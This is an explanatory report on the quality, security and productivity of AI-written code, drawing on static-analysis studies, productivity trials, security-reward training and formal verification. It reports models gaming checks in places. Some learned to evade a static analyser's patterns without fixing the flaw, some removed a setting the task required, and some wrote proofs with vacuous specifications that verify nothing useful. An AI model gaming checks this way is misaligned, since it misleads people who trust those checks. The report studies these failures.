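The method passes `cache` as an argument but never defines it. Python does not look up a name inside a function until that line runs, so the file loads normally, every other method works, and the error appears only when someone calls this method. A maintainer fixed the bug 42 days later by removing the argument.

Any test that ran the method's real code would have failed immediately, so presumably no such test ran. The researchers found the bug with Pylint, which detects undefined names without running the code. The same check before merging would have taken seconds and required no deep understanding of the code.

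Other issues lasted for shorter or longer periods. Claude Code added an exception handler to the archiving tool ArchiveBox that silently ignored every failure to load a file. It lasted a few hours, until a commit that, according to its title, addressed an AI reviewer's comments. An unused variable in Stirling-PDF lasted a day. In a Microsoft project, Copilot wrote code that pasted a user-supplied table name into an SQL query, much as `find_user` did with a name, and the code stayed for several weeks. In December 2024, Devin wrote a web request without a time limit, so the program may wait forever if the other server never answers. That request was still there in the latest version the researchers examined.

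### How long the issues last

Of the 464,900 issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still present in the latest version of the code.

| Time since the commit | Share still present |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

Age makes surprisingly little difference. If issues disappeared at a steady rate, and only 21.3% survived the first three months, then after nine months about

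0.213³ ≈ 1%

would remain. Instead, nearly 23% of the oldest issues were still there. The likeliest explanation is that developers remove most issues soon after they appear, or rewrite the code around them, and that an issue which escapes this early attention tends to stay. The age groups also contain different projects and models, which could account for some of the pattern.

The true survival rate may be higher. The researchers checked 99 cases by hand, and their accuracy figures imply that 39 of the 45 issues their program marked as present really were, while 9 of the 54 it marked as gone had in fact survived. If those error rates held for the whole dataset, the share surviving would be

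0.227 × 39/45 + 0.773 × 9/54 ≈ 33%.

That is a rough correction from a small sample. The program also counted an issue as gone when somebody deleted or completely rewrote the file, even if they had not noticed the problem.

By February 2026, more than 100,000 AI-introduced issues had accumulated in these repositories. The total would have risen steeply even if the assistants had been improving, because the number of AI commits grew sharply from mid-2025.

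### Limits of the commit data

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* has no human comparison group. The researchers decided against one because commits without an AI label may contain generated code, and labelled commits may contain human edits. Their figures therefore cannot show whether 9.1% is high or whether a 22.7% survival rate is unusual. They cite an earlier study by Tufano and colleagues, which found that smells in human-written code also last a long time.

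The study does not cover unlabelled AI use, private companies' code, small projects or most programming languages. About one in seven of the warnings that the researchers checked was a false alarm. Static analysis also misses most policy failures, as well as designs that will be awkward to extend. The study cannot show what review contributed, because its data do not record whether anyone reviewed a commit. A reviewer may have overlooked a surviving issue or thought it harmless, or no reviewer may have had the chance to see it.

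### GitClear's figures on duplication and churn

Static analysis of one file at a time will mostly miss code that somebody has copied from another file. GitClear, a company that analyses code changes, has tracked such copying for several years. Its latest study, with the software company GitKraken, covers 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports these changes from the period before AI tools became common:

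| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Duplicated blocks of five or more lines | +81% |
| Code moved for reuse | −70% |
| Revision of code untouched for over a year | −74% |
| Code that hides errors | +47% |

The rise in hidden errors fits the finding that broad exception handlers are the most common smell in AI commits, and the two teams used different data and methods. GitClear's duplication figure is also compatible with a roughly even balance of smells, because an assistant can tidy one file and still write another version of a function that exists elsewhere.

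It is less clear how much of this AI caused. The study compares periods, and by its own count AI assisted only a quarter of commits. Suppose that commits are all the same size and that the other three quarters had not changed at all. AI-assisted commits would then need to contain about 4.2 times the old rate of duplication to raise the average by 81%, because

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4.2 ≈ 1.8.

That is possible, but the same assumptions cannot produce a 70% fall in moved code, because the average would drop by only 25% even if AI-assisted commits moved nothing. Either AI-assisted commits are several times larger than the rest, or much AI use went unrecorded, or programmers have also been moving less code for reasons largely unrelated to AI.

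GitClear sells code analytics, and one of its reports offers to produce the same data for development teams. It therefore gains from concern about code quality, though it also publishes results that favour AI. GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* summarises a January 2026 study in which heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code as non-users. They also produced 9 times as much churn, meaning code that is rewritten or deleted soon after it is written. Their churn per unit of durable code was therefore between 0.9 and 2.25 times that of non-users. GitClear adds that the difference in output partly reflects who uses AI most. LeadDev's account gives no churn figure for 2026 as a whole, but it reports a remark by GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, that churn had risen "only somewhat" and that duplication had not increased as much as before.

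## Whether later costs cancel the time saved

The critics' last premise is that living with the faults in generated code, or repairing them, uses up a substantial part of the time that the model saved. Five quantities decide whether it does, and a team could in principle count each of them in hours of work:

net gain = time saved in writing − extra review − repair − slower later changes − expected cost of incidents.

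Each term is a difference from writing the code without AI. Human code needs review and repair too, so only the extra hours count. The expected time lost to incidents is the added chance of an incident multiplied by the hours it would take.

### A script and a five-year system

The table applies this account to two imaginary programs, with invented figures.

| Hours | Script used once | System kept for five years |
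|---|---|---|
| Time saved in writing | 3 | 400 |
| Extra review | −0.25 | −60 |
| Repair | −0.25 | −80 |
| Slower later changes | 0 | −240 |
| Expected cost of incidents | −0.1 | −50 |
| Net gain | +2.4 | −30 |

The system's team makes four changes a month, or 240 in five years, and each takes an hour longer than it would on better-structured code. Generated code also adds a 10% chance of an incident in the system that would take up 500 hours, compared with a 1% chance of an error in the script that would take up 10 hours.

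The script is a clear gain because nobody will change it. The system starts with a surplus of 400 − 60 − 80 − 50 = 210 hours, which the slower changes then use up. It breaks even at the 210th change, in the fifth year. If each change takes *i* extra hours, the break-even number of changes is

*n* = 210 / *i*.

At half an hour per change, the system would stay ahead for 420 changes, or nearly nine years.

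The account leaves out the time AI saves on later changes, because a team can use AI for those changes whether a person or AI wrote the first version. It also treats all hours as equally valuable, but a company racing a competitor may value 400 hours saved this spring above 430 hours lost over five years. Hours are also a poor measure of the harm from a leaked customer list.

The result depends heavily on *i*, which researchers have barely measured. Even if *i* were 38 minutes per change, the pessimistic end of the range in Borg and colleagues' randomised trial, the imaginary system would still save 58 hours overall. But that trial involved one small change to a small program, so it may be a poor guide to the hundredth change to a large one.

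### METR's productivity trials

Estimates of the time saved in writing code also disagree. AI users in *Echoes of AI* finished in about 31% less time, but in a randomised trial by METR in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, most an hour or two long, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. Developers in that position have no initial time saving for extra work later to cancel.

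METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) published the results alongside the original ones:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Developers who returned, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

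Both later estimates point to a saving, but neither rules out a slowdown. METR considers them unreliable and thinks they probably understate the saving, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

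A few missing tasks of that kind can greatly change the measured time saving. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9.4 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. If the developer submits only the first nine, the measured saving is 6%. With all ten, it is 21%, because the total falls from 110 hours to 86.6.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a time saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's explanation, since the missing tasks were those on which developers expected AI to help most.

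METR has since tried other methods, including an analysis of seven staff members' Claude Code sessions in January 2026 (METR, 2026). The analysis estimated that AI made the assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on the real gain, because people give the agent tasks that suit it, including some they would not otherwise have done.

In a survey published in May, METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers about the value of their work as well as its speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents put their gain for March 2025 at 1.3 times, but METR's trial, with different people, found a slowdown at around that time. Participants in that trial overestimated AI's effect on their time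 by 40 percentage points on average. METR's staff, who know that result well, gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed.

METR thinks AI was likely saving developers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but its data can't establish how much more. The data also cover only the time to finish a task, not problems the code causes later.

### Output at large companies

Studies inside companies cover many more people, though they usually count completed tasks or merged pull requests instead of hours. Cui, Demirer and colleagues provide the largest randomised evidence, from 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Access to GitHub Copilot, then mainly a tool for completing lines of code, raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), most of the gain went to junior developers, and senior developers who knew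 their codebase gained little or nothing. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that weekly pull requests in the study rose by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

Other randomised field experiments have found no significant change in merged pull requests, according to Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*. Their own study followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers as the company introduced Claude Code and a similar GitHub tool in early 2026. Engineers who adopted the tools merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the increase lasted throughout the four-month study. This estimate is less reliable than one from a randomised experiment because engineers chose whether to adopt the tools.

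Whether AI saves time overall depends on more than the number of merged pull requests, and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also examines some of the other costs and benefits. The study covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

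Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month to 44. The researchers compared developers with their own past and with colleagues in the same month, and attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI. The pull requests also got larger, so developers had not just split the same work into smaller pieces.

**Review.** The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The company coped mainly by reviewing less by hand. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Skipping a review saves time at first but may add repair and incident work later.

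The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, and authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. However, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones in generated code. If many of the faults were new, counting pull requests overstates the gain in output, because some of the added pull requests only repaired generated code.

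Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold but was still only about $19, perhaps what a quarter of an hour of a well-paid engineer's time costs.

AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain was not statistically significant. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the only cause. Still, a team that hopes AI will help it with an old system may not get the gains seen in new ones.

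He and colleagues found no sign that the gain was wearing off. The estimated effect grew from 1.5 times after three months of use to 2 times after nine. Any technical debt the company was taking on had not yet reduced the number of pull requests. But nine months is a short time in the life of a system, and this company had unusually favourable conditions, including unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories. The study also had no data on production incidents, which DORA's surveys link to AI use.

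### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether worse code slows later work. The researchers searched GitHub for projects containing a configuration file for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and treated the file's date as the date of adoption. They found 806 projects that had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, and followed them until August 2025. For comparison, they selected 1,380 projects that had similar histories but had not adopted Cursor.

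Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. Suppose that the complexity of the average Cursor project rises from 100 to 170 over some period, while that of the comparison projects rises from 100 to 120. Some of the first increase would have happened anyway. The estimated effect of Cursor is

170/120 − 1 ≈ 42%.

This comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without Cursor. Nobody can check that directly, but their trends were similar before adoption. Projects that adopted Cursor later also served as comparisons for early adopters until they adopted it themselves.

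| Monthly measure | Estimated effect of Cursor |
|---|---|
| Lines added | +28.6% |
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% |
| Code complexity | +41.6% |
| Duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) |

The average for lines added conceals a short burst. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. The increases in warnings and complexity persisted. (Complexity here is a score for how hard code is to follow, added up over the whole project.)

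A second model estimated whether the extra complexity slowed the projects down. In simplified form, it is

log(lines added next month) = −0.718 × log(complexity now) + 1.044 × Cursor + other terms,

where "Cursor" is 1 for projects that have adopted it and 0 for the rest. The other terms include the project's size and its recent pace. To reduce the risk of mistaking an effect for a cause, the model predicts current complexity from its values two and three months earlier.

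Because both quantities are logarithms, doubling a project's complexity multiplies the lines it adds by 2^−0.718 ≈ 0.61, a fall of 39%. (The paper's text gives 64.5%, but that is the gain from halving complexity.) Doubling the number of warnings cuts the lines added by about 33%. The 41.6% rise in complexity that followed adoption would therefore reduce lines added by

1 − 1.416^−0.718 ≈ 22%.

This effect is large, but too small to explain why the initial gain vanished. In the same model, Cursor multiplies lines added by e^1.044 ≈ 2.8, and a project's complexity would have to reach about 4.3 times its original level to cancel that increase. He et al. suspect that many developers got frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Projects were still adding more lines in months when developers continued to edit the Cursor configuration.

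Project size also weakens the case against Cursor, because larger projects have more warnings and more total complexity whoever writes them. When the second type of model adjusted for growth in project size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. The 9% is a short-run figure, since the model also controls for the previous month's complexity. A team that wrote just as much code by hand would probably have accumulated much of the same technical debt.

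The quality results also depend on the statistical method. With another respected method, the effects on warnings and complexity became slightly negative and not statistically significant, while the rise in lines added remained. The researchers think each month's group had too few projects for this method to detect the effect, and they advise caution about the quality findings.

Lines added are also a poor measure of value. An agent that writes a fourth copy of a function adds more lines than a developer who replaces three copies with one, so a fall in lines added could mean that a team has started cleaning up its code.

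Finally, these projects adopted Cursor before today's agents existed. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), by three of the same researchers, studied more autonomous agents. Speed rose only in projects new to AI coding tools, but warnings and complexity rose both in those projects and in ones that had used such tools before. The quality problem therefore persisted with the newer tools, although it is unclear how much of the rise in warnings and complexity comes from project growth.

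### A consultancy's estimates

Some of the largest figures for the cost of bad code come from Software Improvement Group's *State of Software 2026* (2026). The Dutch consultancy sells a tool for measuring code quality, so it benefits when companies worry about technical debt. It rates maintainability from one to five stars and calculates that raising a system from two stars to four frees 5.8 full-time developers. At €150,000 per developer, that is worth €870,000 a year.

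This estimate covers the cost of poor maintainability in general, not the amount AI has added to it. The consultancy detected AI-generated code in only 1.9% of the business code it examined, most of which is years or decades old. But it reports that AI-generated Java is less maintainable than human-written Java, especially in large systems.

The consultancy's most striking example is FastRender, a web browser engine of more than three million lines that many AI agents built in a week. It estimates that the agents used €10 million to €15 million worth of tokens. It equates this to 50 to 75 years of a developer's work, but at its own rate of €150,000 a year the figure should be 67 to 100. It rated the code 1.1 out of 5 for maintainability, and concludes that companies cannot treat generated code as disposable and regenerate a cleaner version whenever they like.

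FastRender is a poor guide to what agents usually cost. At €3 to €5 per line, it was roughly 20 times as expensive as Carlini's compiler, which cost about 20 cents per line. The consultancy gave both programs low maintainability ratings despite the difference in cost, but it did not measure how long a change to either would take. In experiments by Orlanski and colleagues and by Patel and colleagues, structural scores only weakly predicted whether an agent could make the next change.

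### Whether better models make repair cheap

People who accept that generated code carries extra technical debt can still argue that future models will make it easy to remove. In the imaginary five-year system, suppose that an agent cleans up the code after one year and halves the extra time per change. This saves 0.5 hours on each of the 192 remaining changes, or 96 hours in total. If the clean-up takes 20 hours of people's time, the system ends 46 hours ahead instead of 30 hours behind.

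Software Improvement Group accepts part of this argument. It says AI increasingly makes duplicated or overly complex functions easy to fix, but not faults in how the parts of a large system fit together, and it expects those faults to grow fastest. It doesn't measure how much effort either kind of repair takes with AI. A proper test would have agents clean up old systems, count all the human time this took, and then compare how long people or agents needed to make the same changes to the cleaned and original versions. None of the productivity studies above did this.

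The indirect evidence is mixed. The AI commits that Liu and colleagues tracked removed about as many code smells as they added, so coding tools already do a lot of tidying. Agents are also cheap to run. The newer models on the SlopCodeBench leaderboard cost between $1 and $8 for each extension of a program, even a badly tangled one. At those prices, several failed attempts could still cost less than an hour of a developer's time.

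However, it is hard to tell when a clean-up has failed. The best of those models passed every test at only 16.3% of checkpoints. A clean-up is supposed to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, so somebody has to check that it did, and old systems often have few tests. If that checking took more than 96 hours in the example, the clean-up would not be worth doing even if the agent worked for free. Patel and colleagues' results are also discouraging, because when agents worked on their own code, their performance dropped more on refactoring than on new features or bug fixes.

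It is also unclear how quickly better models reduce people's work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examines what happened when a US export-control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days from 12 June 2026. Most Fable 5 users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores nearly 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro.

Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 throughout. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 (confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). The Fable 5 users also did not slow down when access to the model was suspended. They opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before the model's release and 5.2 after access returned. Across five other model upgrades, switching to the new model did not significantly change the merge rate or the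 share of pull requests that failed automated checks.

This does not refute the argument that repair will take less work in future. Developers were already merging well over 90% of their pull requests, usually without anyone else's approval, so the merge rate had little room to rise and is a weak measure of quality. Hua's main explanation is that people mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. Reorganising a large old system is harder, and a better model may make more difference there. But the study does show that a higher benchmark score does not always bring a visible saving in everyday work.

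A team that expects agents to improve rapidly could also postpone a clean-up until they can do it in less time. In the example, waiting a year means making 48 more changes without saving half an hour on each, a loss of 24 hours. The delay saves time overall only if it shortens the clean-up, including the checking, by more than 24 hours.

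## Ways to hold generated code to more than tests

Teams can try to keep faults out of generated code instead of waiting for agents that can repair it with little effort. Model developers can change what they reward in training. Teams can add checks before merging an agent's code, and for some code they can use a language whose compiler requires a proof that the code meets its specification.

### Rewarding security in training

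*SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) first compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Qwen 3.5 35B, a smaller open model, to find out what agents that write secure code do differently. The comparison used SusVibes tasks for which both models had written working code. Qwen was less than half as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to plan and test for the hidden security risk. Among GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions, defences against the actual vulnerability correlated with passing the security tests (0.47), but security defences in general did not (−0.12).

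The researchers then trained Qwen in two stages, starting with 1,648 successful attempts by a larger model. In most of these, the larger model builds a feature securely. In another 95, it identifies a feature's likely weaknesses before writing any code, and in 110 it writes a test that fails on a vulnerable version and passes on a secure one.

The second stage was reinforcement learning with a reward for security. A solution earns 1 if it works and is secure, 0.5 if it only works, and −0.5 if it does not work. Applied to the four attempts at the lookup function from earlier, the rewards and advantages are:

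| Attempt | *r* | *A* |
|---|---|---|
| Pastes the name into the query | 0.5 | +0.58 |
| Uses a parameterised query | 1 | +1.35 |
| Misspells a column name and crashes | −0.5 | −0.96 |
| Returns every user in the table | −0.5 | −0.96 |

Training now favours the secure query but still reinforces the pasted one, because the other two attempts are worse. If all four attempts worked and only one were secure, the secure one would have an advantage of +1.73 and the three pasted queries would have −0.58 each. This reward therefore discourages insecure code only when most of a model's attempts already work. With a reward for tests alone, those four working attempts would all score the same, and the model would learn nothing from them.

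The −0.5 for secure code that does not work also matters, because a model rewarded only for security could learn to write nothing. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* guards against this by penalising large changes in code length.

Wang and colleagues also tried a different second stage. They gave a copy of the model detailed hints about each attack, then trained the original, which didn't see the hints, to match the copy's predictions. The table shows the percentage of tasks with code that was both working and secure, except in the last row, which shows results for ordinary coding.

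| Tasks | Qwen | After worked examples | Then security reward | Or then hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBaxBench (new web backends) | 18.5 | 32.2 | 33.9 | 32.9 |
| PatchEval-Gen (existing projects) | 13.3 | 12.7 | 14.0 | 15.3 |
| BaxBench, unseen weakness types | 10.7 | 13.6 | 17.9 | 13.6 |
| SusVibes, unseen weakness types | 7.7 | 12.8 | 15.4 | 19.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.9 | 65.0 | 63.4 | 64.7 |

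The best version scored 6.9 points higher than the original model on BaxBench overall. The gains extended to types of weakness absent from the training data, and security training did not reduce the model's general coding ability. The final scores are still low, and even the best version failed four in five of the SusVibes tasks with unseen weaknesses.

These results only weakly support the view that models write insecure code because they were rewarded for passing tests. On AutoBaxBench, 13.7 of the 15.4 points gained came from the worked examples, before the security reward had any effect. The reward also did not make working code more likely to be secure. About 55% of Qwen's working programs there were secure at the start, 68% after the worked examples and 67% after the reward, so the last small gain came from writing more programs that worked. Even that gain may be overstated, because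 an appendix lists 420 AutoBaxBench tasks and 100 PatchEval-Gen tasks for the second stage of training, the same numbers as in the evaluation, which suggests the model may have been trained on the tasks used to test it.

The reward helped more with unseen weaknesses, but even there it added only 6 successes in 140 BaxBench tasks and 2 in 78 SusVibes tasks. The researchers also did not run the same second stage with a reward for functional tests alone, which would have isolated the effect of rewarding security. *SecureVibe* does show that a model's insecure defaults can change with fairly little training, wherever they came from.

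### Feeding static analysis back to the agent

Teams that cannot retrain a model can still check its output. Static analysis is clearly worth using for simple mistakes, such as the undefined variable in Firecrawl, but its security warnings are less reliable. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, compared two tools with human verdicts on 1,080 generated samples. Semgrep matched the human verdict 65% of the time and CodeQL 61%.

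Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, gave models static analysis warnings while the models were generating code. In one version, the system ran Semgrep after every completed line. If Semgrep raised an alert, the system deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the warning to the prompt and let the model continue.

The best case was DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, 73 Python tasks whose typical solutions trigger such warnings. The share of programs that worked and were secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4%, with 1.7 times as many output tokens. Without any analysis tool, the model reached 63.5% by criticising and rewriting its own code, but this took 18.3 times the original token count. Semgrep's main contribution was apparently to reduce the number of tokens needed for the improvement. The improvement also broke some programs,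 since the share that worked fell from 96% to 82%.

Results were worse on other benchmarks. On SecEvalPlus, whose flaws rarely match a suspicious pattern, the tools flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, which left the model almost nothing to act on. On BaxBench, the most common alert was for servers that accept connections on every network address, a setting the tasks required. The models removed it in 79 of 83 cases, despite an instruction in the prompt to put the task first. DeepSeek's share of working and secure programs fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. Two older Qwen models did not improve significantly on any benchmark.

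False alarms cause this kind of damage, and they were common. Between 39% and 52% of the working RiskyPy programs that the tools flagged were safe, according to the language model that judged security. (The judge is itself fallible, but it agreed with each of two human experts more often than they agreed with each other.)

A team also should not measure an agent's success with the same tool that guides it. DeepSeek's share of working RiskyPy programs with no alerts rose by 47 points, but its share of working and secure programs rose by only 12. The models had partly learned to avoid the patterns the tool flags without removing the danger.

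### Review by a second model

A second model can look for faults that no list of patterns covers. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 real pull requests. Each had introduced a bug that the project merged and fixed only later, so any review at the time had missed it.

The best systems found about a third of the bugs. GPT-5.2, when it criticised and revised its own review, found 46% of the high-severity bugs and 27% of the medium ones. Such a review is worthwhile as a second look, though the benchmark leaves out bugs that a model classified as impossible to spot from the code change. Newer models may find more.

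The commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist found only 8% of the bugs, even though 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by its comments could not have known how many bugs it missed. Pereira and colleagues recommend testing AI reviewers on known bugs first, and using them to assist human reviewers, not to decide what gets merged.

Unhelpful comments from AI reviewers take up the time of human reviewers who already have too much to read. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared AI reviewers' comments with 1,505 reference comments. About 7% to 8% of Claude Code's comments matched one, so a developer would read roughly 13 comments for each match. For the specialised system that the paper introduces, 25% to 38% of comments matched, but the system found no more than a fifth of the reference issues. Some unmatched comments may have been correct, so these figures may overstate the number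 of false alarms.

### Agents that write attack tests

The YAML importer passed 33 of its author's checks because none of them simulated an attack. One remedy is to have an agent write tests that simulate attacks. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) introduces SecGent, a system that writes such tests before any code exists.

SecGent first searches the CWE catalogue for weaknesses that might arise in the task. One agent uses the task description and those entries to write an ordinary test and an attack test. Another writes the code without seeing either test, and can make up to two repairs if the code fails. The system keeps a repair only if it fixes one kind of failure without causing the other. Since the agent writing the tests never sees the code, it cannot copy the code's mistakes into the tests. However, both agents run on the same model,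 so they may misread the request in the same way.

One task shows why SecGent needs both attack tests and ordinary tests. A JavaScript function has to store a user-supplied value for a web response header. If the value contains a line break, an attacker can add extra headers. A model given security advice but no tests blocked the line breaks and also rejected legitimate lists of preferred languages. That version would pass an attack test but fail an ordinary test that used such a list.

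Al Mamun and Uddin compared SecGent with a plain request and with a second agent that reviews the code and can send it back. The table shows the percentage of attempts that produced working, secure code on 119 short tasks in five programming languages.

| | Four open models (average) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 51.7% | 81.2% |
| Review by a second agent | 59.1% | 87.9% |
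| SecGent | 71.6% | 92.1% |

Tests account for only part of SecGent's lead. Repairing code after test failures raised the success rate by at most 6.7% over the same system without this step, mainly by restoring functionality. Most of the security gain therefore came from telling the model which weaknesses to consider, which is more specific than a general reminder to write secure code. However, each task was a single function built around a known type of weakness.

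Agents can write good attack tests once they know what to attack. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave an agent past vulnerabilities and their fixes, then ran the tests it wrote on 2,450 working solutions by other agents. The tests caught 98.6% of the vulnerable solutions and wrongly rejected 2.8% of the secure ones. Tests by the projects' own developers caught 98.3% but wrongly rejected 16.7%, mostly because they required some detail of the original fix, much like the overly narrow tests in SWE-bench. The researchers treated a verdict as correct if both sets of tests agreed on it, so these rates don't count any mistakes the two sets shared.

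Attack tests are most dependable for preventing a known flaw from coming back, because an agent that tests new code has no past vulnerability to work from. They can also help choose training examples. After a small Qwen model was trained on solutions that passed the *AuraForge* tests, the share of its code on SusVibes that was both working and secure rose from 2.1% to 5.9%.

### Scheduled refactoring

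None of these checks would stop an agent from writing a fourth copy of the lookup query. A team can schedule refactoring to remove such copies, for example by having an agent look for duplicated code every few weeks. There is much less evidence for this than for the security checks. Quality prompts did little to slow the later decline in SlopCodeBench, which is a reason to clean up repeatedly. However, refactoring was also the task where agents' performance dropped most when they worked on their own code.

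By Fowler's inequality, a clean-up makes more sense before a group of planned changes than on a fixed date. Refactoring is also easier to check than new code in one respect, because the old program shows what the new one should do. A team can run both programs on the same recorded inputs and look for differences. That would expose a function that now returns `None` instead of raising an error, if one of the inputs leaves out the setting.

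### Code that must come with a proof

Recorded inputs still cover only some of the cases. In proof languages such as Dafny and Lean, a programmer can write a specification and have the computer check that the code meets it for every possible input. The tool rejects the code if the proof fails. Dafny passes most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, while Lean needs a more explicit proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Passing this check is a far stronger condition than compiling in Python or Java, but the code can still be wrong if the specification is wrong or incomplete.

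Suppose somebody wants a function that sorts a list of whole numbers, and specifies that no element of the result may be larger than one that comes after it. In Dafny, the line beginning with `ensures` states this requirement:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The sorting function ignores its input and returns an empty list. The Dafny verifier correctly accepts it, because the specification only requires the output to be in order, and an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same elements as the input.

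Closing the gap takes some care. The table shows which results different specifications allow for the input [3, 1, 3], whose correct result is [1, 3, 3].

| The result must be in order and | A wrong result that still qualifies |
|---|---|
| (nothing else) | [] |
| have the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| have the same length and contain the same values | [1, 1, 3] |
| contain each value as many times as the input does | none |

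The last requirement takes one more line:

```dafny
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records how many times each value occurs. Dafny now rejects the empty list because it cannot prove that the list matches every possible input. An ordinary test with [3, 1, 3] would also have caught the mistake, so it makes sense to test even proved code. The complete specification still sets no limit on running time, so a very slow sorting function would satisfy it.

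### How well models write verified code

Models often leave such gaps. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reran an existing method in which a model writes Dafny code that a tool then translates into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for a set of simple tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line at all, so Dafny had checked basic properties, such as whether the program eventually stops, without checking that it gave the right answer. Only 1.9% had an `ensures` line that referred to the separate specification. (A requirement written out in full on that line can also be meaningful, so the other 3.4% were not necessarily empty.)

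The researchers' own system rejects code without such a reference. It fully verified 52% of its attempts on one set of Rust problems and 22% on another, but 11.5% and 14.8% of these verified programs failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, though errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also be responsible. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification requires only that the result is not negative, so a function that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes.

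*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of Lean code, found a similar gap. In one setup, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 produced certified solutions to 148 of 161 problems, but only 56 were acceptable from specification to proof.

Success rates depend heavily on how much the model has to write. In *VeriContest* (2026), the strongest model wrote working code for 97.5% of competition problems, a correct specification for 57.2% and a proof for 13.8%. It got all three right for 6.8%. By contrast, in *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) verified 92.7% of the programs in DafnyBench, where the specification comes with the task. Success rates also depend on the language. According to *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash solved 40% of a set of 77 tasks in Dafny but only 8% in Lean, while a system built for Lean solved 62%.

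Newer models have since overtaken the ones in all these studies, and proof-writing in particular has improved very quickly. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They checked the proof with several independent programs and separately confirmed that it proved the intended statement, which experts had already vetted. The sorting function lacked that second safeguard. Most software also lacks it, because nobody has written down precisely what the software should do, let alone had experts vet that description.

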